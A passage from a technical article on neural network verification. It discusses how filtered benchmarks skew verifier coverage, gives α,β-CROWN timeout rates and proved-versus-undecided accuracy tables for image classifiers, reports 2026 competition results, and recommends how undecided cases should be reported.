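The invented test set shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose the benchmark's designer removes the 27 images that the attack can break and the 40 that CROWN can prove. The full pipeline settles 11 of the remaining 23 images (48%), compared with 78 of the original 90 (87%). The attack's share of the verdicts drops from 27 in 78 to zero.

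Filtered benchmarks are useful for comparing methods on hard cases, but to estimate the running time or coverage of tests on a particular network, an engineer needs an unfiltered sample of its inputs. König also cautions that competition teams see the benchmarks beforehand and adjust their tools to them. Someone who runs the same tools with default settings may get worse results.

### What α,β-CROWN leaves undecided

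Kaulen also ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks trained to make proofs easier. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, 2,994 (about 5%) of the 60,000 cases timed out. The rate ranged from 1.32% to 14.33% across the networks. The timeouts alone took about 830 hours of computing.

The table compares a standard and a wider version of each network. The last column adds the undecided cases to the proved ones, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

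| Dataset and ε | Version | Standard accuracy | Proved | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
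| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255, the standard network's verified accuracy is almost six points higher, but the wide network could be more robust if most of its undecided cases are safe. The ranges overlap in the other two pairs as well, so none of the three comparisons shows which version is more robust, even though verified accuracy differs within every pair.

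The competition benchmark drawn from this study contains ten cases per network, three of which had timed out in the study. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the full test sets. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the benchmark's 60 problems, or 63%, compared with 95% of the cases in the full study.

### The largest networks and inputs in 2026

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. It had 18 properties to prove, some covering changes to a single pixel and others covering changes to every pixel. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each.

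A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins had the most inputs, 1.2 million, and its network had 1.8 million parameters. Four tools found counterexamples for all six of its properties. This shows that attacks can handle inputs of this size, but not that verifiers can complete proofs for them.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 properties undecided. Transformers contain products and other curved functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

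Memory limits the size of a single layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used CROWN to bound a network with one hidden layer and about 1.1 billion weights. This took 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, or 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. They measured memory use and did not try to prove or disprove a difficult property. With splitting, the adjustable slopes for each neuron, rather than the weights, became the memory bottleneck, so dividing the weights between GPUs helped less.

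### What "undecided" should mean

An undecided verdict isn't good evidence that the network fails or that it is safe. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes problems built so that the property is known to hold. α,β-CROWN proved many of them but timed out on some of the harder ones, and NeuralSAT and PyRAT timed out on more. In SoundnessBench, which contains planted counterexamples, an attack with 1,000 restarts missed most of them.

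A report should therefore list undecided cases separately, with the time limit, the hardware and the attack's budget. For each case, it should also give the verifier's best lower bound on the margin and the lowest margin the attack found. If these are −0.01 and 0.4, a little more work on the proof might be enough. If they are −30 and 0.002, a different attack may be worth trying. When a decision requires a guarantee, an undecided case counts as unproved, however long the attack ran.
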